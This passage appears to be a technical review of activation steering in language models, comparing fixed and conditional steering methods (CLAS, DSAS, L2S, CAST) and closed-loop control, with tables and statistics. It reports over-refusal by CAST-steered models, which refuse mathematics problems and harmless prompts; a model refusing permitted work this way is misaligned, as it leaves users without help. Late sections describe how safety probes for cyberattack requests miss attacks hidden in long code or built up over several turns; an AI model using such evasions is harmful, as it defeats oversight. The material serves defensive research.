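None of the eight refusal vectors (mean-difference and ITI in each of these four models) passed the control test, even on ordinary prompts. Only the four mean-difference vectors passed the utility test. The ITI vector lowered Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on the general benchmarks by 11 percentage points. Gemma's mean-difference vector was the only one to pass the robustness test, for the reason above.

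Steering can fail on altered prompts even when the shift it causes in the network's activations does not weaken. With the ITI vector in Llama-2-13B, the Base64 alteration made the shift in the final input token's activation larger and its direction more consistent across questions, but the target probability fell from 0.75 to 0.49.

### Extracting in one format and steering in another

A vector can also carry features of the prompts it came from. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson studied this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), using four models and seven simple relations, such as antonyms and plurals. They wrote prompts with several examples of each relation in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice.

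The researchers built two kinds of vector from the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. A function vector uses the heads that do most to produce the correct answer. They found these by copying each head's output into a run with scrambled examples and measuring how much the correct answer's probability rose. A concept vector uses the heads whose outputs for the same relation are most similar across all formats. In every model, the five highest-ranked heads for function vectors and the five for concept vectors had no heads in common.

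Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. To test how this affects steering, the researchers mixed examples of English antonyms with examples of translation into French, and ended the prompt with a new word. For "salty", the unsteered 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave a probability of 49% to the first part of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added antonym vectors from each format.

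| Source of the antonym vector | Largest gains with the function vector | Largest gain with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su" and "dou", +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| English multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The fragments "su" and "dou" begin the French words *sucré* and *doux*, which both mean "sweet". So the French function vector kept the relation but also pushed the output towards French. The multiple-choice vector mainly added the bracket that comes before an answer letter in that format.

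Concept vectors were more consistent across formats, but their effects were generally smaller when the formats matched. They also had almost no effect on prompts without examples. Opiełka and colleagues infer that concept vectors can strengthen a relation already present in the prompt but cannot introduce one. This limits their use for steering, which often has to produce a behaviour without any cue in the prompt.

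Longer texts pose a similar problem. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests 36 vectors extracted from prompts designed to bring out a style. The traits became significantly weaker when the researchers used the vectors for summaries and emails.

However, a weak effect in a new setting does not always mean that the vector transferred badly. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors meant to make models acknowledge cues in their written reasoning. The size of the effect depended mainly on the dataset a vector was applied to and much less on the dataset it was trained on. Vectors from every dataset worked on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, even though some of these vectors had no effect on their own training dataset. Tan and colleagues' measure, relative steerability, largely corrects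 for such differences between settings.

### Predicting where a vector will work

Trying a vector at every layer is expensive. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a cheaper test, the Linear Accessibility Profile. It relies on the logit lens, which takes an activation from an intermediate layer and applies the model's final output step to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist. For a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", the lens either gives "France" as the most likely next token or it does not. The main measure is

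A_lin = share of prompts for which the lens gives the correct token

Billa calculated it at each layer. The reasoning is that a steering vector changes the next token through the same output step, so steering should work if that step turns the vector into a higher score for the target token.

To look for information the lens misses, Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to correct the activation before the output step. If even the corrected activation gives the wrong token, the concept is probably not yet present at that layer, and no steering method should work there. If only the corrected activation gives the right token, the concept is present in a form that a mean-difference vector is unlikely to reach.

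Billa tested the measure on 24 concepts with two possible answers each, in five models. A concept's highest A_lin at any layer predicted its strongest steering effect, with rank correlations from 0.86 to 0.91. As a rule of thumb, Billa expects negligible steering when A_lin is below 0.05 and workable steering when it is above 0.1. Part of the correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both A_lin and steering effect. Among concepts with A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, but at least 0.84 in the two largest.

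The measure also helps to choose a layer. In Gemma-2-2B, adding a vector from London to Paris at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", while the same kind of vector had no effect at layer 13, where A_lin was zero. But for geography questions in general, the layer with the highest A_lin gave only 0.1% of the best possible effect.

Two other exceptions show that A_lin does not account for the vector's direction or the token's starting probability. One concept about odd and even numbers had an A_lin of 0.27, but its vector did not point towards the token "odd", and steering had almost no effect. For gender, A_lin was 0.50 and the vector pointed towards "she", but the model already gave that token a probability of about 0.4, and steering raised it by only 0.012.

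A trained linear classifier could identify a concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, even at early layers where steering had no effect. A conditional controller could therefore detect the right inputs perfectly and still have no effect, if it steers at a layer where steering does not work.

Billa validated the profile on tasks with single-token answers, testing it across concepts and layers but not across prompt formats or languages. An engineer could calculate A_lin on prompts from a new setting, but it is an open question whether a lower value would predict that steering works less well there. Behaviours such as refusal need a different measure because no single token expresses them.

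### Which failures a variable coefficient could repair

A fixed vector can fail on a new input because its direction is wrong for that input, because its strength is wrong, or because the concept is not linearly accessible at the layer. For small pushes, calculus separates errors of direction from errors of strength:

change in the behaviour score ≈ α(g·v)

Here g is the gradient of the behaviour score at the current activation. It points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and it is longer where the score is more sensitive to changes in the activation. Suppose v is (1, 0), the fixed coefficient is 2, and every input needs its score to rise by 2.

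| Gradient g | Change with α = 2 | Coefficient needed |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +2 | 2 |
| (4, 0) | +8 | 0.5 |
| (0.25, 0) | +0.5 | 8 |
| (−1, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | none works |

For the inputs that need coefficients of 0.5 and 8, the fixed vector has the right direction but the wrong strength. An input-dependent coefficient is designed to solve this problem, but it may not succeed when an input needs a large coefficient. In experiments described in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths did not work on about a quarter of prompts. A coefficient of 8 almost always changed the score, but it often made the text incoherent or irrelevant.

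If the vector steers the model away from the intended behaviour, CLAS could reverse it, while a gate between 0 and 1 could only turn it off, which would prevent the harm without producing the behaviour.

When the gradient is perpendicular to the vector, no coefficient helps. The multiple-choice vector for "salty" came close to this. A smaller coefficient would add less of the unwanted bracket and a larger one would probably add more, but neither would produce "sweet" instead. This input needs another direction, which a controller such as L2S could supply if its training covered similar cases.

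If a concept is not linearly accessible at a layer, a variable coefficient cannot steer it there either. Steering at another layer may work, and if the concept is present in nonlinear form, a more flexible change to the activation might steer it. Billa suggests this possibility but did not test it. If the concept is absent from the activations, even a hypernetwork cannot amplify it.

How much a variable coefficient can help thus depends on how often steering fails because of the vector's strength rather than its direction. Braun attributes failures much more to direction, partly because the lengths of the training differences varied by similar proportions in steerable and unsteerable datasets. This is better evidence that direction causes failures than that strength does not. The length of a training difference is the distance between two versions of a prompt, which may not match how strongly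 a new prompt must be steered.

Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate the benefit of a variable coefficient. Suppose a vector pushes mainly towards the letter B. A controller could learn to use a positive coefficient when B is the target answer and a negative one when A is. Its score would rise on every question in that format, including held-out ones, but it would have learned to choose letters and might not change the behaviour in ordinary text.

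## Comparing conditional and fixed steering on new inputs

When test prompts resemble the training prompts, a learned coefficient can do far better than a fixed one, mainly on tasks where the fixed vector barely works. Few experiments compare the two on inputs that differ from the training data, and their results are mixed.

### CLAS and a fixed coefficient on 11 tasks

Hsu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They steered four models towards 11 behaviours, such as solving mathematics problems step by step or writing in ornate language, using prompts that did not ask for the behaviour. CLAS and the fixed coefficient steered along the same directions at every layer, and both used the same ten training completions per task to set their strength. The researchers chose the fixed coefficient by trying a range of values and keeping the one whose answers scored best. They tested both methods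 on 50 other prompts per task. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed coefficient | DSAS | CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.8 | 65.1 | 67.7 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.4 | 74.4 | 76.6 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.0 | 73.8 | 75.4 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.4 | 51.3 | 49.0 | 58.9 |

CLAS also beat the fixed coefficient when the directions came from two other extraction methods, but its lead varied from 1.6 to 21.4 points across the 12 pairings of method and model.

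The lead varies even more between tasks. The next table shows Qwen's individual scores on six of the 11 tasks, along with the gain averaged over the four models. In the prompted condition, the model received an instruction to produce the behaviour and no steering.

| Task | Gain of CLAS over fixed, four models | Qwen unsteered | Qwen fixed | Qwen CLAS | Qwen prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | +35.25 | 0 | 10 | 96 | 98 |
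| Step-by-step mathematics | +34 | 32 | 30 | 88 | 90 |
| Translation | +21.75 | 38 | 51 | 77 | 96 |
| Positive sentiment | +1.5 | 5 | 92 | 96 | 94 |
| Refusing toxic requests | −0.5 | 83 | 96 | 97 | 68 |
| Ornate style | −4.75 | 7 | 69 | 89 | 85 |

On sentiment, the fixed vector left little room for improvement. On mathematics, it did slightly worse than no steering, so almost all the possible improvement was still available to CLAS. Mathematics and repetition together account for 61% of Qwen's total gain, and the median gain across its 11 tasks is 11 points, about half the mean. The result for ornate style was negative overall but varied by model. CLAS was 20 points better than the fixed vector on Qwen and 19 points worse on the largest Llama.

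Prompting averaged 80.1 on Qwen, below CLAS, but only because of two tasks about refusal. Prompting rarely got the model to answer harmful requests (13, against 88 for CLAS), and it was less effective than CLAS at making the model refuse toxic ones. On the other nine tasks, prompting averaged 88.9 and CLAS 85.1, so an engineer may not need either kind of steering when a prompt can produce the behaviour.

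To test whether CLAS's lead comes from its training method, which makes the ten completions more probable, Hsu and colleagues trained fixed coefficients the same way. On Qwen, a single coefficient scored 49.0 and a separate coefficient for each layer scored 54.3. Both scored below the 65.1 from a fixed coefficient chosen by trying values, so the training method puts a fixed coefficient at a disadvantage. The rise from 54.3 to CLAS's 86.5 comes from letting the coefficient depend on the activation.

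### Why DSAS did no better

DSAS also adapts to the activation, but it scored higher than the fixed coefficient in only five of the 12 pairings and lower in six. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to its training objective, which rewards the gate only for detecting when to steer, and to its single global strength, which multiplies every gate and cannot suit every layer when activations are longer in some layers than in others.

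Their other results suggest that the training objective matters more. Giving each layer its own fixed coefficient added 3 to 8 points, and making those coefficients depend on the activation added another 23 to 37.

The 11-task comparison was also poorly suited to showing DSAS's main benefit. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues designed DSAS to reduce toxicity while leaving harmless text alone, and they found that it improved this trade-off for existing steering methods. But every test prompt in the comparison called for steering, so a perfect detector would have steered on all of them, making DSAS equivalent to fixed steering.

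### Steering along random directions

Hsu and colleagues also replaced the extracted directions with random ones. With a fixed coefficient, Qwen averaged 32.0, almost exactly its unsteered score. With CLAS it averaged 72.4, more than it did with a fixed coefficient and the extracted directions. In the Llama models, CLAS with random directions scored 5 to 11 points lower than a fixed coefficient with the extracted directions. CLAS scored 64.0 on Qwen even when it could change only one entry of the activation at each layer.

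The approximation from the previous section, change ≈ α(g·v), suggests how steering along a random direction v can work. Such a direction is nearly, but rarely exactly, perpendicular to the gradient g. Suppose g·v is 0.1 at one token and −0.1 at the next. A fixed coefficient of 5 changes the behaviour score by 0.5 and then −0.5, which cancel out. Coefficients of 5 and then −5 change it by 0.5 both times. A controller that learns when to switch the coefficient's sign can therefore add up many small effects, over many tokens and layers, that would cancel out under a fixed coefficient.

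Random directions did not work equally well everywhere. Averaged over the four models, CLAS improved on the unsteered score by these amounts:

| Task | Extracted directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 89 | 90 |
| Step-by-step mathematics | 52 | 50 |
| Positive sentiment | 77 | 37 |
| Ornate style | 70 | 7 |

For style, the direction largely determines the behaviour, and a fixed coefficient is enough to produce it. For mathematics and repetition, where CLAS had its largest leads, most of what it learned must be in the sensing vectors, which compute the coefficients. The direction comes from as many as 200 labelled prompts, but the sensing vectors come from ten completions, so an engineer could verify that a direction is reliable and still know little about how the controller will behave on unfamiliar text.

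The direction does affect specificity. When Hsu and colleagues steered Qwen towards step-by-step mathematics and tested it on all 11 tasks, its average accuracy fell by 11.4 points with random directions and rose by 1.3 points with extracted directions.

### New prompts from the same source

All these test prompts were new, but they came from the same datasets as the training prompts. A controller trained on ten mathematics word problems, for example, was tested on 50 more from the same collection. Success shows that CLAS did not merely memorize the ten prompts. It could still rely on misleading cues that the whole collection shares, such as length or format, and tests on held-out prompts from the same source cannot reveal this.

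Hsu and colleagues did test side effects outside CLAS's training data, by giving a controller trained for one task prompts from ten others. They told the model what to do and measured how much steering lowered its accuracy. CLAS lowered accuracy less than the fixed coefficient in all four models when steering towards mathematics, but more in three of the four when steering towards refusal of toxic requests. Some of the loss from refusal steering is appropriate, since such a model may rightly refuse to summarize adult content, but much of it is not. In Llama-3.1-70B, the CLAS refusal controller lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions by 88 points, while the fixed vector lowered it by 6. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, fixed steering lowered translation accuracy by 91 points, while CLAS lowered it by only 14. CLAS's clear advantage on familiar tasks did not carry over to side effects on unfamiliar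 ones.

### Imitating a prompt token by token

Heyman and Vandeputte trained their controller to reproduce the uneven pushes that a written instruction produces. They tested it on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with 20 training questions and 20 test questions for each trait. The model answered each test question ten times. To compare methods at equal text quality, they searched for the strength at which each method's answers were as coherent as those from prompting. The table shows how strongly those answers expressed the trait, out of 100.

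| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific push, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant push, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific push, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

When steering was applied at one layer, token-specific coefficients added 9 to 25 points. When it was applied at all layers, the difference ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 5. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers can redistribute the effect of constant steering to the tokens where it is needed. A fixed baseline that steers only one layer can therefore make a conditional controller look better than it is. The CLAS comparison avoids this problem because both methods steered every layer.

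Token-specific coefficients helped more with instructions about format. At one layer, they raised compliance to between 55% and 66% across four models, while a constant push reached only 11% to 19%. However, both methods used a fixed strength of 1 here, so a search might have found a better constant push. In the largest of the four models, prompting still reached 86%, compared with 72% for the best controller. Some instructions in this test include a number, such as how many sections to write, and a controller trained for "several sections" has no input for that number.

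The test questions were new, but they covered the same traits and came from the same generation process as the training questions. Like the main CLAS results, these results therefore provide little evidence about distribution shift.

### Predicting a vector for each query

Parekh and colleagues ran a similar test of L2S, which predicts the whole steering vector from the query. They split 1,531 image-and-text queries at random, training on 80% and testing on the rest, so all 12 categories of query appeared in training. For each method, they used the greatest steering strength that kept response quality within 10% of the unsteered model's.

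The experiment compared L2S with two fixed vectors. One was the average of the target vectors for all queries, which mixed vectors that steer the model to treat a request as harmful with vectors that steer it to refer the user to an expert. The other came only from the prompts about harm.

| | Unsafe answers | Answers that recommend an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 27.6% | 25.0% |
| Fixed vector, mixed prompts | 16.1% | 32.9% |
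| Fixed vector, harm prompts only | 8.9% | 27.6% |
| L2S | 8.2% | 39.5% |

The share of unsafe answers is an average over several thresholds of a safety classifier, and the share that recommend an expert covers only questions about law, money and health. L2S looks much safer than the mixed vector, but the difference in harmfulness between L2S and the vector from harm prompts alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.75). The evidence for an advantage is stronger on expert advice, where the harm vector often made the model treat innocent questions as dangerous. But the published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 76 expert-advice questions, in which case the model would have recommended an expert 30 times with L2S and 21 times with the harm vector. Parekh and colleagues report no significance test for this difference.

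L2S had a clearer advantage on questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. The correct steering vector depends on the answer, so the mean vector helps little. On the easiest of three sets, accuracy was 84.1% without steering, 83.5% with the mean vector and 87.7% with L2S. Vectors computed with knowledge of the right answer reached 89.9%. L2S thus achieved 62% of the gain possible with those vectors, but only 34% on the hardest set.

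The captioning test changed the task more, from answering yes-or-no questions to writing full descriptions. L2S lowered two measures of invented objects by about one point each, and an AI judge preferred its captions 64% of the time. These results compare L2S only with the unsteered model, so a fixed vector might have done as well.

The hidden units in L2S use the tanh function, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. This limits how badly L2S can fail on an unusual query because, unlike the ReLU version considered earlier, the network cannot predict ever larger vectors as its input grows.

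### Closed-loop steering of robots

Experiments with robots come closer to a real shift. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) steered models that predict what a robot's cameras will see next and how it should move. They compared open-loop steering, which adds the same vector regardless of the activation, with closed-loop steering, which measures the activation and then corrects it.

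In its simplest form, the closed-loop rule is

h' = h + K(β − v·h)v

Here v is a direction of length 1, v·h is the current strength of the feature, β is its target strength, and K, the gain, sets how much of the error β − v·h to correct. If β is 2 and K is 1, a feature strength of 0.5 gets a push of 1.5, a strength of 2 gets none, and a strength of 3 gets a push of −1. Multiplying out the bracket gives the CLAS formula with w = −Kv and b = Kβ, except that the designer derives these weights from the direction and the target instead of fitting them to completions. For K between 0 and 1, each correction shrinks the error, so errors along v do not build up from layer to layer as they can with a learned w.

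Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) developed this approach for language models in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. They approximate each layer with a linear function to predict how a push will affect later layers. They then use the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control engineering, to choose gains that balance the remaining error against the size of the pushes. In practice, K is a matrix for each layer. Because the linear approximations change little from one input to another, gains computed once can work for many inputs.

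Hong and colleagues tested three robot models on simulated tasks, such as placing two objects in a basket. They turned the camera, moved the gripper's starting position or added noise to the images. For each kind of change, they extracted directions from normal and altered versions of one task, then used them on that task and several others. The success rates in the table cover only the held-out tasks, while the published averages also include the source task.

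| Model and change | Unsteered | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera | 49.2% | 50.8% | 59.2% |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper | 65.0% | 62.5% | 75.8% |
| Cosmos-Policy, noise | 24.2% | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| DiT4DiT, gripper | 69.9% | 67.8% | 73.3% |
| DiT4DiT, noise | 13.3% | 33.3% | 51.7% |
| LingBot-VA, camera | 43.8% | 42.5% | 46.3% |
| LingBot-VA, gripper | 73.8% | 71.3% | 75.0% |
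| LingBot-VA, noise | 52.5% | 33.8% | 52.5% |

Closed-loop steering did better than fixed steering in seven of the eight rows. The exception is noise in Cosmos-Policy, where fixed steering did better by 10 points. Hong and colleagues suggest that noise shifts this model's activations in such a distinct direction that simple addition is enough.

Steering barely improved LingBot-VA under any input change. In this model, activations from normal and altered inputs overlapped heavily, so the extracted directions did not separate them. Across models and tasks, poor separation was associated with small gains from steering. With noisy images, open-loop steering lowered LingBot-VA's performance by 19 points, while closed-loop steering did not lower it. Measuring the activation can prevent steering too strongly, but it cannot compensate for a direction that does not represent the problem.

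These experiments tested new tasks but not new kinds of disturbance, since the directions for a turned camera came from examples with a turned camera. Hong and colleagues also found that no single direction worked for all ten tasks, so they grouped tasks whose activations responded similarly. The results for Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT therefore apply to tasks that pass this similarity check. For language models, Gurgurov and colleagues tested whether jointly trained gates transfer to unseen languages, but with several controls acting at once.

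### How many test prompts are enough

For a score p on n independent prompts, the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 50 prompts has a margin of 11 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 69% to 91%. The margin is wider for the gap between two methods because both scores are uncertain. It is wider still when testing whether a shift lowers one method's score more than the other's, because that comparison involves four scores. The table gives these margins in percentage points, assuming every score is near 80% and the errors are independent.

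| Prompts per score | One score | Gap between two methods | Change in that gap under a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 | 15.7 | 22.2 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 7.8 | 11.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

By this standard, the 4-point lead of CLAS on sentiment in Qwen could be chance, but its 58-point lead on mathematics is too large to be. Averaged over 11 tasks and 550 prompts, CLAS leads by 21 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. That margin applies only to these tasks, and the average could be very different on others.

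Running both methods on the same prompts gives more information, provided the researchers report where the methods disagree. Suppose one method gets 40 of 50 prompts right and the other gets 35. If they differ on only five prompts and the higher-scoring method wins all five, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If they differ on 15 and the higher-scoring method wins ten, the scores are the same, but a split this uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

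Collecting more answers to the same prompts is no substitute for testing on new prompts. Heyman and Vandeputte collected 200 answers per trait, but these came from only 20 questions, and the ten answers to one question tend to succeed or fail together. Retraining the controller doesn't replace new prompts either. Across four training runs of CLAS, the averages for Qwen had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but this doesn't measure how much the results would vary with a different set of test prompts.

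### A minimum fair comparison

Conditional and fixed steering should use the same directions, layers and tokens. Otherwise, gains from a better direction or from steering in more places can be mistaken for the benefit of a variable coefficient. When a controller predicts its own direction, as L2S does, the fixed baseline should be the best single vector obtainable from the same training data. For example, if Parekh and colleagues had tested only the mixed vector, L2S would have looked much safer than fixed steering.

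The methods also need the same tuning data, and each should be tuned with the procedure that suits it. The comparison of CLAS with LoRA, a common type of adapter, shows why the data matters. With ten completions per task on Qwen, CLAS scored 86.5 and LoRA scored 71.7, but CLAS had also used the labelled prompts that produced its directions. With 100 completions, CLAS scored 88.6 and LoRA scored 87.7.

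The engineer should then freeze every strength and threshold before seeing any results from the shifted inputs. An unfamiliar prompt can make a learned coefficient too large. If the engineer lowers the overall strength after seeing the resulting errors, the test no longer measures the failure a user would have experienced.

The comparison should include unsteered and prompted versions of the model in both the familiar and the shifted setting. The unsteered scores are needed to calculate retention and to tell whether steering helped. Comparing the controller with prompting shows whether it is worth building, though prompting can also fail under a shift. When Hong and colleagues broke a robot's instruction into smaller steps, Cosmos-Policy's average success rate with noisy images fell from 26.7% to 0.7%.

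This design needs eight scores: unsteered, prompted, fixed and conditional, each on familiar and shifted inputs. With 1,000 prompts per score, it can detect a 5-point change in the gap between the fixed and conditional methods. To help explain the result, the engineer can add a ninth score by averaging the controller's coefficient at each layer over the familiar inputs and steering the shifted inputs with those fixed averages. If the averages do as well as the full controller, reading the activation did not help on the shifted inputs.

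## Checking when the controller acts, and limiting its errors

Unlike a fixed vector, a conditional controller can act at the wrong time, because its gate may misclassify an unfamiliar input. The controller can fail to push an input that needs it (a miss) or push one that doesn't (a false alarm). The hit rate is the share of inputs needing a push that get one, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other inputs that get one.

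### How accurately CAST's conditions work

Lee and colleagues tested CAST's harmfulness condition on seven models, using 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They measured how often the models refused, which is only indirect evidence of how often the gate opened. The table gives the refusal rates, in percent, for four of the models.

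| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always on | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always on | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100 | 90.7 | 0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the gate's accuracy. In Hermes 2 Pro, the always-on vector raised refusals of harmful prompts by 78.7 points and CAST raised them by 64.0, or 81% as much. On harmless prompts, the always-on vector raised refusals by 90.8 points and CAST raised them by 1.4, or 1.5% as much. If the vector works equally well on prompts that open the gate and prompts that don't, the gate opens on 81% of harmful prompts (the hit rate) and 1.5% of harmless ones (the false-alarm rate). The same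 calculation gives hit rates of 76% to 83% and false-alarm rates of 0.6% to 7% in six of the models. It doesn't work for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, where CAST produced more refusals than the always-on vector.

The test prompts were close to the training prompts. A language model had written the harmful training prompts as variations on Sorry-Bench prompts, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca. The scoring was also crude. It counted any answer that contained a word from a list that included "sorry", "illegal" and "harm" as a refusal, so a full answer with a safety warning could be counted as a refusal.

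Lee and colleagues did test some unfamiliar categories by reversing a condition, so that the model answered only one kind of prompt, such as health questions, and refused everything else. The model also refused prompts about gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware, none of which had been used to train the conditions. But a reversed condition refuses by default, so the model handles an unfamiliar category correctly unless it resembles the permitted one. The method worked better when the permitted category was hate speech than when it was legal opinions, which overlap with other topics.

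### Mathematics problems and near misses

Tests on inputs less like the training data have found many more false alarms. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared CAST with its own refusal method on three chat models. Without steering, the models solved between 79% and 96% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. With CAST, all three scored zero on both GSM8K and a harder set called MATH. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the gate mistook the problems for malicious prompts. Yet CAST had little effect on harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B answered 90.0% of these with CAST and 92.4% without it. Testing only questions that seemed likely to confuse the gate would therefore have missed the failure on mathematics.

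The strength of the steering probably contributed. When Sheng and colleagues applied their own refusal vector to every prompt, Llama still solved 65% of GSM8K problems, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily ruin an answer.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) looked for errors close to the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. For each of four models, they collected 50 prompts that had led the model to give harmful instructions. A language model then wrote 19 harmful variants of each prompt and ten similar but harmless prompts, five that kept the structure of the request and five that reused its dangerous words. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

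| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always on | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always on | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 | 95.6 | 82.5 | 1.4 | 33.2 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2 | 89.9 | 67.5 | 0.8 | 36.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 | 88.4 | 81.5 | 2.9 | 52.2 | 29.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2 | 87.1 | 58.5 | 1.2 | 71.6 | 23.2 |

The calculation used for Hermes 2 Pro now gives false-alarm rates between 22% and 53%, compared with at most 7% on Alpaca prompts. This comparison is approximate because the always-on vector and CAST may have used different strengths here. The harmless prompts that CAST refused were mainly those structured like harmful prompts in Llama and those containing dangerous words in Gemma.

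A general benchmark would not have revealed the problem. CAST lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.07 points, while the model's refusals of harmless neighbours rose by 26.3 points.

Some gates lose almost all their selectivity on unfamiliar tasks. *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) tested a gate that compares each token's activation with stored reference examples. On a task unlike those examples, the gate opened on 98% of tokens, which made it almost equivalent to a fixed vector.

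Other gates still work when the inputs change. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's activations) that detects when the model has mixed up the items in its prompt and triggers a repair. With its weights frozen, the probe detected errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models tested, whether the change was new vocabulary, new distracting text or a different amount of interfering material. When two of these changes were combined, the probe still did better in five of the six models.

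### Probes on long prompts and long conversations

The most detailed evidence about such classifiers comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), in which Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes flag requests instead of steering the model, but they do the same job as a gate. The study informed the probes that Google uses in Gemini.

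The training data included short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations, but no very long prompts. For the long-context test, the researchers placed attack requests before, after or among large amounts of code. In the multi-turn test, conversations began innocently and became malicious over several turns. The table gives error rates in percent for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the requests.

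| Classifier | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long context | Misses, multi-turn | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 44.0 |
| Attention probe, best short window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 |
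| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 |

Averaging a probe's token scores fails on long prompts because harmless tokens dilute the signal. Suppose a linear probe gives each of 90 attack tokens a score of 10 and every other token −1. The attack alone averages 10, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is −0.999. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but this helped little on long prompts.

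Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of an alarming score, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of containing at least one such score, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. Kramár and colleagues chose a design that takes a weighted average of the scores within each window of ten tokens, then uses the highest average. An attack still stands out in its own window, but a single odd token has less influence.

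Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. Neither remedy helped much against multi-turn attacks, even though the training data included them. The malicious intent in these attacks emerges over several turns, so a short window may contain too little of it.

Steering gates may have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues warn that the averaging behind CAST's condition vectors could introduce biases related to length.

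### What the errors cost

When few inputs need steering, even a small false-alarm rate can cause many needless interventions. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests need steering, and that a gate has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% on familiar inputs. Suppose also that these rates change to 70% and 5% when the inputs shift.

| Method | Steered correctly | Missed | Pushed needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
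| Gate, familiar inputs | 95 | 5 | 99 |
| Gate, shifted inputs | 70 | 30 | 495 |
| Always-on vector | 100 | 0 | 9,900 |
| No steering | 0 | 100 | 0 |

On familiar inputs, 49% of the gate's pushes go to requests that need them, but after the shift 12% do. The drop would look much smaller on a test set with equal numbers of requests that do and don't need a push, where the figures would be 99% and 93%. Lee and colleagues chose CAST's thresholds on a balanced set like this, so the thresholds may make it act too readily where harmful prompts are rare.

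The best method depends on how much harm each type of error does. Let M be the harm from a miss and P the harm from a needless push. On familiar inputs, the total harm is 5M + 99P with the gate, 9,900P with the always-on vector and 100M with no steering. The gate is therefore the best choice when a miss is between about 1 and 1,960 times as harmful as a needless push. After the shift, the gate's total rises to 30M + 495P, and the range narrows to about 7 to 314 times.

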